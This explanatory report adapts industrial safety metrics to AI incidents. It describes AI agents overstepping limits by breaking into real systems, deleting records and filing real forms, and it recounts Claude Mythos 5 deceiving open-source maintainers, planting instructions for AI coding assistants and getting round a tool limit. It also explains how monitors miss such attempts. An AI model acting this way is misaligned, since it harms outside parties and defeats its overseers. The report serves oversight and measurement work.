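A rate per **conversation** accounts for how often people use a chatbot, but conversations range from three messages to several thousand. Some of the suicides in the news followed very long exchanges, and Mengesha and colleagues note that models can get worse as a conversation goes on. A rate per conversation averages these exchanges with many short ones. Restricting the denominator to relevant conversations helps, but someone has to decide which ones are relevant. If a developer's detector starts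 picking up milder remarks, the share of bad replies will probably fall even if the replies don't improve.

The number of incidents per **task** is useful to a customer deciding whether to delegate a piece of work, but it misleads when the work changes. Anthropic says each of its seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so it makes little sense to compare them with one-minute lookups. Even among tasks of the same length, the rate could rise because customers had given the agent more passwords.

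Using **actions** as the denominator accounts for the length of a task, but unnecessary actions lower the rate. An agent that opens every file twice takes more actions, so its rate falls even if it deletes just as many records by mistake. One bad decision can also lead to thousands of actions, as in the Hugging Face breach, so treating each action as a separate opportunity for harm would greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

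**Hours of autonomous work** are the closest equivalent to the hours worked in the recordable injury rate, and they are useful for deciding how long to leave an agent unattended. But an hourly rate also depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that works twice as fast and makes the same number of errors per task will have twice as many errors per hour. Time spent waiting for a program to finish lowers the rate because it adds hours with almost no risk.

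For agents, a rate per task is probably the best starting point, provided the developer groups tasks by similar length and access. The developer could then report, for example, how often an agent that was able to delete customer data did so without permission. This requires more record-keeping than dividing all incidents by the number of conversations, but it keeps a large number of easy tasks from hiding a problem in the dangerous ones.

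### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best data on incident rates of any AI system, because US companies must report their crashes and at least one of them publishes its mileage. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
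|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The risk of a crash per mile depends on where and when the miles are driven. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet could lower its overall rate by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix. Waymo therefore adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where it drives most, and leaves out freeways. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo could not adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

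Crashes also have to be counted the same way for both groups. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet whose vehicles crash as often as human-driven ones look 74% worse.

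About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such adjustment to the other two rows.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but an outside study, *Rise of the machines*, broadly agrees. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, which summarises it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies had to file between 2021 and 2024, which included incidents such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that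 standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

The outcome of the comparison depends on the filter. If 22% is also about right for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every reported crash would give a rate of about 5.8 per million miles, 43% higher than the rate for human drivers. The filter required judgement, and others might draw the line elsewhere, but using unfiltered data would have been a much bigger mistake.

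A rate could not be calculated for any other company. Cruise had 50 crashes that passed the test and Zoox had 10, but neither published its driverless mileage, so nobody can tell from those numbers which was safer.

Rates are also easier to compare as crashes per mile than as miles per crash. Suppose one fleet averages 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first fleet's crash rate is 25% lower than theirs and the second's is 50% lower.

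#### News reports as a substitute

Incident reporting isn't mandatory for most AI systems, so researchers have to use news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tests how well this works for driverless cars in California, where companies must report collisions within ten days. It compares the companies' reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

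The two had little in common. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the official count went as high as 22, and the correlation between them was only 0.12 (1 would be a perfect match). Allowing for news that arrived two months late raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The results matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 months, although its dates span only 74.)

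Part of the mismatch may come from coverage, because the database includes some incidents outside California and some in Teslas that a human was supervising. But this problem is typical of news data, and most kinds of AI incident have no official record to check the news data against.

The study also divides the news incidents by the miles that companies reported to the state. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw count was flat while the rate per million miles fell. The researchers conclude that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the decline in the rate was too uncertain to establish this (p = 0.274). If the risk per mile had not changed, a trend at least that strong would still appear about 27% of the time.

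Where nobody records exposure, researchers need a proxy, which can be very indirect. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, the same study uses the number of "stars" programmers gave eight popular tools on the software site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. Adjusted for stars and media attention, the estimated risk jumps in March 2022, about a year before the raw incident count surges. The result holds whether stars lose half their weight in 6, 12 or 24 months. But stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, and a fraudster can make thousands of deepfakes without starring anything.

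### What a record of zero can show

A system with no incidents still has an incident rate, and the amount of exposure sets a limit on how high it could be. Suppose that each trial has the same small chance p of a failure, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

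(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could still have a true death rate of up to about 3%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles.

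Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is now close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that mileage alone does not establish how its death rate compares with the national rate. Waymo's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in a single category. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo's software has changed over the course of those miles.

The rule is more useful for Waymo's individual cities. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three of them because it has had none there.

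| City | Waymo's miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Serious crashes expected at human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The absence of serious crashes is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would almost certainly have had one over the same distance. It is weak evidence in Atlanta, because a fleet with average human drivers would have had no serious crashes there about 15% of the time, and the upper limit is well above the human rate. The evidence from Austin is borderline.

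If AI agents completed a million tasks without a destructive action, the rate would probably be below 3 in a million. At 10 million tasks a month, that still allows up to 30 destructive actions a month. If the developer's monitors catch only 70% of destructive actions, a million tasks with none detected would raise the limit to 3 ÷ (0.7 × 1 million), or about 4.3 in a million.

Small test sets give much weaker evidence of a model's true rate. If a new model took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's 43 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 7%. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 36%. These ranges may be too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

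### How much of an injury rate is chance

When incidents are independent and fairly rare, the count varies from year to year even if nothing about the system changes. In about 95% of years, it differs from its average by no more than twice the square root of that average. At a site that averages 100 injuries a year, the count will usually be between 80 and 120, which is within 20% of the average. At a site that averages 16, it will usually be between 8 and 24, which is within 50%.

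Small counts are a serious problem for the recordable injury rate. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' example, a machinery manufacturer's rate of 3.5 was based on only 7 injuries. The 95% range for its underlying rate runs from about 1.4 to 7.2, which includes both the median and the average for its trade. The manufacturer may well be safer than its competitors, but one year of data is not enough to establish that.

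Large sites are only somewhat better off. At a refinery with 4,500 workers, a drop at least as large as one from 45 injuries to 36 would happen by chance in about one year in six. Managers would probably still celebrate that 20% drop as an improvement.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analysed 17 years of data on the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), another name for the recordable injury rate. The data covered more than 3 trillion hours of work. They found that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. They recommended no longer using it to compare companies, projects or teams, and publishing it with a range instead of as a single figure with two decimal places.

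The result is consistent with injuries having causes and with safety work reducing them. Chance averages out over more workers and longer periods, so a lasting fall across a whole industry can be real even when the change at one firm is noise. But to know a rate of 1.0 to within 10%, a company needs about 384 injuries, which means about 77 million hours of work, or a full year's work for 38,000 people.

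Chance has little effect on a chatbot developer's measured rate of common failures. If the developer finds 100,000 violations in 100 million conversations, chance contributes an error of well under 1% of the rate's value. Most of the uncertainty will come from whether the classifier recognises violations correctly, and collecting more conversations does not reduce it. The rate's precision may therefore make it look more trustworthy than it is.

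Grave incidents, like those at the small manufacturer, are too few to give a precise rate. Anthropic's four break-ins are compatible with an underlying average of between about 1 and 10 over a similar period. If the company found two or eight the next year, with the same exposure and the same quality of search, chance could explain the difference.

Pooling data across developers would help, as it does for injury rates. If three developers each record a million tasks without an incident, each can rule out only rates above about 3 in a million, but together they could rule out an average rate above about 1 in a million. They would have to use the same definition of an incident, count tasks in the same way and search their records equally well. Because the pooled figure would be an average, one developer could still have a considerably higher rate than the other two.

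## Near misses and safeguard failures as warnings

When serious incidents are too rare to give a useful rate, as Anthropic's four break-ins were, the usual remedy is to count more frequent events earlier in the same chain, such as failed alarms or actions that a safeguard stops.

Safety professionals divide indicators into two kinds. A lagging indicator measures harm or failure that has already happened, such as the number of burns in a year. A leading indicator measures conditions or safeguards and should warn of harm before it happens. One example might be the share of alarms that technicians tested on time. Many useful indicators don't fit neatly into either category.

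### Leading, lagging or neither

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins shows that neither the Baker panel nor Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used the terms "leading" and "lagging" consistently. The panel at one point treated lagging indicators as measures of harm, such as injuries and property damage, but its examples included failed alarms and releases of material, which often harm nobody. The indicator it most wanted BP to adopt was a lagging one that combined counts of fires, explosions, releases and process injuries.

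The HSE's 2006 guide to process safety indicators covers three types of measure. Hopkins found that the guide implies three different ways of labelling them:

| Measure | By the guide's formal definition | By most of its examples | By its distinction between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests done on schedule | not covered | leading | leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | leading | leading | lagging |
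| Alarms that fail in use | lagging | lagging | lagging |

The middle row changes because both labels are reasonable. An alarm that fails a test has not yet failed in an emergency, so the result is an early warning. But the failed test also means that the plant has been running without a working alarm, perhaps for months.

Hopkins sees little point in settling the definitions. He thinks a company should ask whether a measure shows how well its safeguards work, and whether the events it counts happen often enough to give a rate. Whether they do depends on what he calls the level of zoom. A whole industry may have enough deaths each year for a meaningful death rate, while one site may go many years without any. In 2005, BP's internal investigation of the Texas City explosion had similarly recommended using either leading indicators or lagging indicators of more frequent incidents.

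He also ranks the three types, putting failures in use first because each one brings the plant closer to a disaster. If they are too rare to count, the company should measure earlier events in the chain, going back only as far as it needs to. His example is Chinese coal mining, which by his figures killed well over 10,000 miners a year. More safety audits would have been a step in the right direction, but nobody would have concluded that the mines were safer if the death rate had stayed the same.

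Measures of activity come last because they don't show what the activity found. A plant can be late in testing equipment that all works, or test everything on time and find much of it broken. The overdue inspections at Texas City, for example, showed that the refinery was not checking its tanks, but not how many were faulty.

In *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators*, Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008), three HSE specialists who worked with hazardous sites, told companies not to worry too much about whether an indicator was leading or lagging, since they could spend a long time deciding. They recommended counting the smallest detectable departure from safe operation, such as each time a vessel overfills, instead of waiting for a spill. They still used the distinction to pair this count with a check on the work that should have prevented overfilling, because the count alone does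 not show why vessels overfilled. Their evidence that this approach helped was informal feedback from companies, and the HSE had not yet measured the benefits against the effort.

Calling a measure "leading" can still mislead, because it implies that the measure predicts something. A company that applies the term to its training figures is assuming that the training prevents accidents. As a partial check, Travers and colleagues suggest replacing the share of staff who attended a course with the share who can explain or demonstrate the task safely. The company would still have to compare that figure with later accidents to know whether it predicts them.

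### The four tiers of RP 754

The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, sorts process safety indicators into four tiers in a standard called Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, publishes matching guidance. Its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) traces the effort partly to recommendations that the Baker panel and the US Chemical Safety Board made after Texas City.

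Tier 1 covers major releases of hazardous material and tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 covers near misses, including demands on safety systems (occasions when a safety device has to act). Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management systems, including whether staff test equipment and finish repairs on time.

A hypothetical fuel tank could pass through all four in a year. Suppose that a release within one hour counts as tier 1 above 1,000 kilograms and as tier 2 above 100. (The real thresholds depend on the substance.)

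1. In March, technicians miss the scheduled test of the tank's high-level alarm. This adds one overdue test to tier 4.
2. In June, an operator misjudges the level and overfills the tank. The alarm stays silent, but an automatic valve stops the flow before anything spills. This is a tier 3 event.
3. In August, an operator makes the same mistake. The valve sticks for a few minutes and 300 kilograms of fuel run down the side, which is a tier 2 release.
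4. In November, the valve doesn't close at all. The tank loses 5,000 kilograms, a tier 1 release even if nothing ignites.

The three later events began with the same error and the same failed alarm, and differed mainly in what the valve did. A company that counted only major releases would have learned of the problem in November, after missing three chances to fix it.

A site can also miss warnings even if it counts every event. If it has 300 tier 3 events a year and most involve a harmless pump that trips too easily, one more from a hazardous tank will barely change the total. Managers therefore need the events grouped by hazard. They should also respond to a strange event that happens only once, such as the one that preceded the Longford explosion, even though they can't calculate a rate from it.

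The tiers resemble Heinrich's triangle when drawn as a diagram, with a few major releases at the top and many lesser events below, and people could easily read them as a fixed ratio. RP 754 has a better basis than the triangle because it leaves out falls and cuts. The rock falls in Yorio and Moore's study of mines and the rising losses of containment at Texas City are some evidence that events of the right kind give warning, but neither is a test of the tiers themselves.

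Companies can compare tier 1 and 2 events because the thresholds are the same for everyone, but these events are rare at any one site. Tiers 3 and 4 include more events and should give earlier warning, but they are hard to compare because each company chooses its own measures. CCPS says the line between leading and lagging indicators lies somewhere around tiers 3 and 4, but it is indistinct and depends partly on how each company defines a near miss.

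Shared thresholds can also change. The 2021 revision moved outdoor releases of strong acids from tier 1 to the lowest category of tier 2, and removed moderate acids from tier 2, because corrosive releases had tended to do less damage than toxic or flammable ones. The reason is sensible, but CCPS acknowledges that companies may report fewer events while spilling just as much acid. Anyone who compared a plant's 2020 and 2022 figures without adjusting them could mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in safety.

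### The same tiers for AI agents

The tiers carry over to AI agents with few changes:

| Tier | Chemical plant | AI agent | Example from Anthropic's models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major release | Serious harm | Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records |
| 2 | Lesser release | Unauthorised action with little harm | Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications |
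| 3 | Demand on a safety system | Attempt that a safeguard stopped | A monitor blocks an agent that tries to leave its test environment |
| 4 | Overdue tests and repairs | Overdue fixes, untested monitors, slow detection | Nobody had made sure that a test environment was cut off from the internet |

After its break-ins, Anthropic built the monitor in the third row. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Each confirmed block fits naturally in tier 3, like a valve closing on an overfilled tank.

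Tier 3 needs a second count, for attempts that get past a safeguard without causing harm. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited several faults in their test setups, though no model had compromised an outside system. The equivalent in the tank example is an alarm that fails to sound while the valve still works. By Hopkins's reasoning, these cases deserve more attention than attempts that the first safeguard stopped, because fewer safeguards remained to prevent harm.

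AI developers can also measure how close a near miss came to being worse by re-running it. Refineries generally cannot, because repeating a near miss such as an overfilled tank could start a fire. In one of the four break-ins, an internal research model entered outside accounts, then worked out that they were real and stopped. Anthropic re-ran the model from points within the transcript and found that it usually continued the attack, so the good ending may have been luck. If a developer re-ran a near miss 100 times and 70 runs ended in serious harm, it could roughly estimate a 70% chance that such an event becomes a major one.

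The estimate would depend on how realistic the re-runs were. When Anthropic replicated the Claude Mythos 5 incident, its newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better or worse when the consequences are real.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's report of October 9, 2026 covers four kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-reading tool. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

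Most of this belongs in tier 2, although the first kind would have belonged in tier 1 if the commands had damaged the server. The link shorteners probably belong in tier 3, because the report mentions them as a way Claude got around one of Anthropic's own safeguards, not as an attack on anyone.

The false homicide tip is harder to classify. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

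The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. In one sense this was a near miss, since a safeguard worked, but that safeguard was the website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control and had no reason to rely on. The next false tip might go to a site without a filter, and a detective might spend a day on it. It would therefore be better to count an action in tier 2 once it reaches an outside system, even if somebody there stops it. Otherwise, a developer could take credit for precautions taken by its potential victims.

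The visa applications should be treated the same way, because again nothing at Anthropic had prevented their submission. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that they went to the real site after practice versions failed to load. A tier 4 count of broken practice sites would have pointed to this hazard before any application was submitted. Anthropic warned its outside testing partners on August 31 that agents often look for another way to complete a task when a target is offline.

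The dates also show why it helps to count mild events promptly. If somebody had noticed the single application in May within a few days and fixed the practice site, the 19 in August might not have happened.

### Time to detection

Time to detection is the interval between an incident and the moment the developer learns of it. It belongs in tier 4 because it measures the condition of a safeguard. The gaps in 2026 were long:

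| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | about 7 months |
| Earliest of the first three break-ins disclosed | April | July | about 3 months |
| False police tip | July 18 | late September | about 10 weeks |

How the developer found an incident also matters. Anthropic began the July search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, its outside investigator. In both cases, Anthropic was responding to something outside the company rather than to an alert from a monitor. Before then, it had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

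Such a sample can easily miss a rare failure. A 10% sample of transcripts would have had only about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including any of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

A monitor that works during a run can prevent harm as well as discover it. Even in the shortest break-in run, an alert in the first hour would have left a person about nine hours to intervene, while a review the following week could only have established what had happened.

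The people affected also need to know how long the developer takes to tell them. The Philadelphia police heard about the tip on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster notification alone would have shortened the delay only a little.

An average time to detection can be misleading, because it includes only incidents that someone has found. Suppose a developer finds five incidents within a day each, then searches its old records and discovers one from 200 days earlier. Its average rises from 1 day to about 34, although the search was an improvement. Detection times for recent incidents look short until slower discoveries arrive, because an incident that happened a month ago can't yet have taken more than a month to find.

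It would be more informative to publish the share of each month's known incidents that the developer found within a day, a week and three months of their occurrence, and to revise those shares whenever an old incident is discovered. The figures should separate incidents that live monitors caught from those that later searches found.

### Overdue fixes and untested monitors

The three types of measure in the HSE's guide also work for AI safeguards. For a test environment that should have no internet access, a developer could count how often staff checked the isolation on schedule, how often the check failed, and how often a model reached the internet during a real test, as happened in the break-ins. Anthropic says it had relied largely on the environment's configuration and needed several more layers of protection, including a process for verifying that the environment was sealed. It now asks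 its partners to verify this before every evaluation.

A count of completed checks would probably have been at or near zero before July, and reporting that accurately would have been a better warning than any incident rate. The check takes little work compared with searching 481 million transcripts.

The number of overdue fixes is another useful indicator. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. Flagged environments needed a human decision, and faults arrived faster than staff could deal with them. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It suspects that such faults contributed to the later incidents. If so, the growing backlog was a warning, although nobody can say how many unfixed environments correspond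 to one break-in.

A developer's backlog of open problems could fall because the developer fixes them quickly or because its reviewers close them too easily. Anthropic's human reviewers, for example, had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. Having a second reviewer re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags would help to distinguish the two causes.

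Monitors also need testing on more than a handful of past incidents. When Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three break-ins it had studied in depth, it found that the filter that blocks dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

The company can get a better estimate by planting prohibited attempts. If staff have agents make 200 and the monitor catches 160, its true catch rate for attempts like those is probably between 74% and 85%. That range may not hold for other kinds of attempts. The monitor that would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 break-in relies on the model's written reasoning, and the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor. Planted attempts without such reasoning would give too high a catch rate.

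### What a rise in blocked attempts means

Suppose that a developer's safeguards blocked 100 unauthorised attempts in one month and 200 in the next. The count is the product of three quantities:

blocked attempts = tasks × attempts per task × share of attempts blocked

Any of the three could have doubled. In this invented example, each row after the first changes only one of them:

| | Tasks | Attempts per million tasks | Share blocked | Blocked | Got through |
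|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 million | 250 | 40% | 100 | 150 |
| More use | 2 million | 250 | 40% | 200 | 300 |
| Better safeguard | 1 million | 250 | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| Worse model | 1 million | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |

The system blocks 200 attempts in all three cases, but six times as many get through in two of them as in the third. We can't tell from the rise in blocked attempts alone whether the system has become safer or more dangerous.

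Three other figures separate the explanations. The number of tasks shows whether use has grown. The share of planted attempts that the safeguard catches shows whether it has become better at catching them. The number of attempts in a set of test scenarios, which the developer runs on each new model, shows whether the model makes more attempts under the same conditions. Anthropic's simulated replication of the Claude Mythos 5 incident is an example of this kind of test. The scenarios have to stay the same from one model to the next, and they should stay out of the training data.

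If the developer trusts its estimate of the share of attempts blocked, it can also estimate the total number of attempts. If 200 attempts were blocked and that share is 80%, there were about 250 attempts in total (200 ÷ 0.8). If the share is 40%, there were about 500.

Another check is to compare what two different monitors detect, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one monitor reads the agent's actions and flags 80 genuine attempts, another watches network traffic and flags 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The first monitor caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80%. If it also catches 80% of all attempts, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. Together the monitors found 92 (80 + 60 − 48), so about 8 escaped both.

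This assumes that the monitors miss attempts independently. But both probably catch the clumsy attempts and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed attempts too low. It is best to treat 8 as a minimum.

The developer should also check for changes in its own rules. If it bans a tool that agents used freely last month, blocked attempts will rise even though use, detection and the model are unchanged. An agent that tries the same blocked action 50 times in one task would add 50 to a count of attempts but only 1 to a count of tasks with at least one attempt, and the second count is usually easier to interpret. Both counts should exclude false alarms.

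### Whether near-miss reports should be mandatory

Most AI reporting laws require a report only after harm occurs, so developers can keep near misses private. GovAI, a research organisation, wants governments to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. This is the first of seven recommendations in its September 2026 brief. GovAI argues that the public learned of that summer's incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. It also considers the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach useful but too limited.

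GovAI's case also implies that mandatory reports would help a regulator find faults that affect several developers, who may use the same testing partner or the same software to contain their agents. One near miss at each company looks like a minor local fault, but a regulator who received all the reports could recognise that the fault was shared.

The obvious objection to near-miss reporting is the workload, which depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts any event that could have caused harm but didn't. Almost any blocked action could meet that definition. If a developer blocks 200,000 actions a month and each takes half an hour to report, reporting them all would take 100,000 hours a month, or roughly 600 full-time staff.

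The regulator would have a problem too. If 1 blocked action in 10,000 could have led to serious harm, 20 important reports would arrive each month among 199,980 trivial ones. Officials might miss those 20, and the volume of reports would make oversight look more thorough than it was.

These objections are strong reasons not to report every near miss separately, but they don't justify reporting none. A workable rule would require an individual report when an attempt got past at least one safeguard and could realistically have caused serious harm. For the rest, the developer would report monthly totals, along with the number of tasks and the tested catch rate. GovAI also limits its proposal for independent investigations to sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, although someone still has to decide which ones qualify. Re-running a near miss would provide some evidence for that decision.

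Secrecy is a harder problem, because a useful report may describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Developers could send the details to the regulator in confidence and publish only the totals, but a central file of unfixed flaws would be a target for hackers. The regulator should therefore collect no more technical detail than it needs, and publish the lessons once the flaws are fixed.

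Requiring a company to report what it finds also gives it a reason to look less carefully. GovAI proposes to reduce this incentive with trial "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports, and with rules on which data developers must preserve. The preservation rules matter more if a company is determined not to look, because an investigator can later search only the transcripts that were kept.

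## Severity levels and weights

A count treats every incident alike, so making more serious incidents count for more requires grading them. Most schemes sort incidents into levels. Some also give each level a severity weight, the number of points an incident at that level adds to a total. The grade can reflect the harm an incident caused or the harm it could easily have caused, and for AI agents the two often differ greatly.

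### An attack that harmed nobody

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the agent searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, for terms related to the exercise. It found a real open-source project, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, and submitted malicious code disguised as a fix for a crash.

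The agent then tried to get the code accepted. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that follows the campaign for about 34 hours. The agent emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding assistant that might read them. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then vouched for the code from a second account. The agent had planned to wait a few minutes before posting to make the endorsement look independent.

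A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that some of the agents' actions had a limited effect. Judged by its outcome, this was one of the mildest incidents of the summer, but in October AISI (2026) described it as "still a serious incident". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considered the model's behaviour severe.

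"Severe" can refer to the harm done (actual severity), to the harm that could credibly have followed (potential severity), or to how badly the system behaved. Anthropic's complaint about dishonesty concerns behaviour. Rating behaviour is useful to the people who train the model but is a poor guide to harm, since an agent can lie elaborately without hurting anyone or wipe a database through an honest mistake. When Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no other cases "of similar or worse severity", a reader needs to know which sense the company used, because a search for actual harm could miss an attack like the one in AISI's test.

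The potential severity of that attack was high, because if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have entered software that other people use. AISI judged that several cases came close to succeeding, that the outcome depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. But that monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran, so the detection might easily have come too late.

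In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the attempt was a fluke. They edited the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, then let the model continue in a simulation with no real internet access. Their edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, the models said an attack would harm real people.

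So the attempt was not bad luck. But potential severity also depends on how often a maintainer would have accepted the code, which these re-runs do not show. The only direct evidence of this is one real campaign, which failed.

### Points for fires and leaks

In the process industries, CCPS scores the actual harm from a major release, the top tier of its four-tier system, by assigning 1, 3, 9 or 27 points to each consequence. The table below simplifies four of the five consequence categories.

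| Points | People | Cost of fire or explosion | Size of release | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A worker needs more than first aid | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 times the threshold | Under 3 hours |
| 3 | A worker misses work, or an outsider needs more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 times | 3 to 24 hours |
| 9 | A worker dies, or an outsider goes to hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 times | 24 to 48 hours |
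| 27 | Several workers die, an outsider dies, or several outsiders go to hospital | $100 million or more | 27 times or more | Over 48 hours |

The fifth category is environmental damage outside the site, which uses the same bands of cost and also considers harm to wildlife.

An event scores in every category that applies. A fire that kills one worker (9 points), does $2 million of damage (3) and forces a five-hour evacuation (3) scores 15. The company adds up the points for all its events and converts the total to a rate in the same way as the recordable injury rate:

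severity rate = (total points × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

At a site with 2 million hours of work, that one fire gives a severity rate of 1.5. The guide puts the highest possible score for one event at 135 (27 × 5), but its footnote excludes points for release size when there is a fire or explosion, which seems to limit any event to 108.

The American Petroleum Institute has required companies that follow its standard to report these weightings since 2021. The points have the virtue of resting mostly on things that two people can check, such as hours and dollars. CCPS wants trained staff who measure the same event to get the same result, and these bands make that likelier than words such as "serious" would. (The wildlife criteria are vaguer, with "small", "medium" and "large" left to local regulations or company guidelines.)

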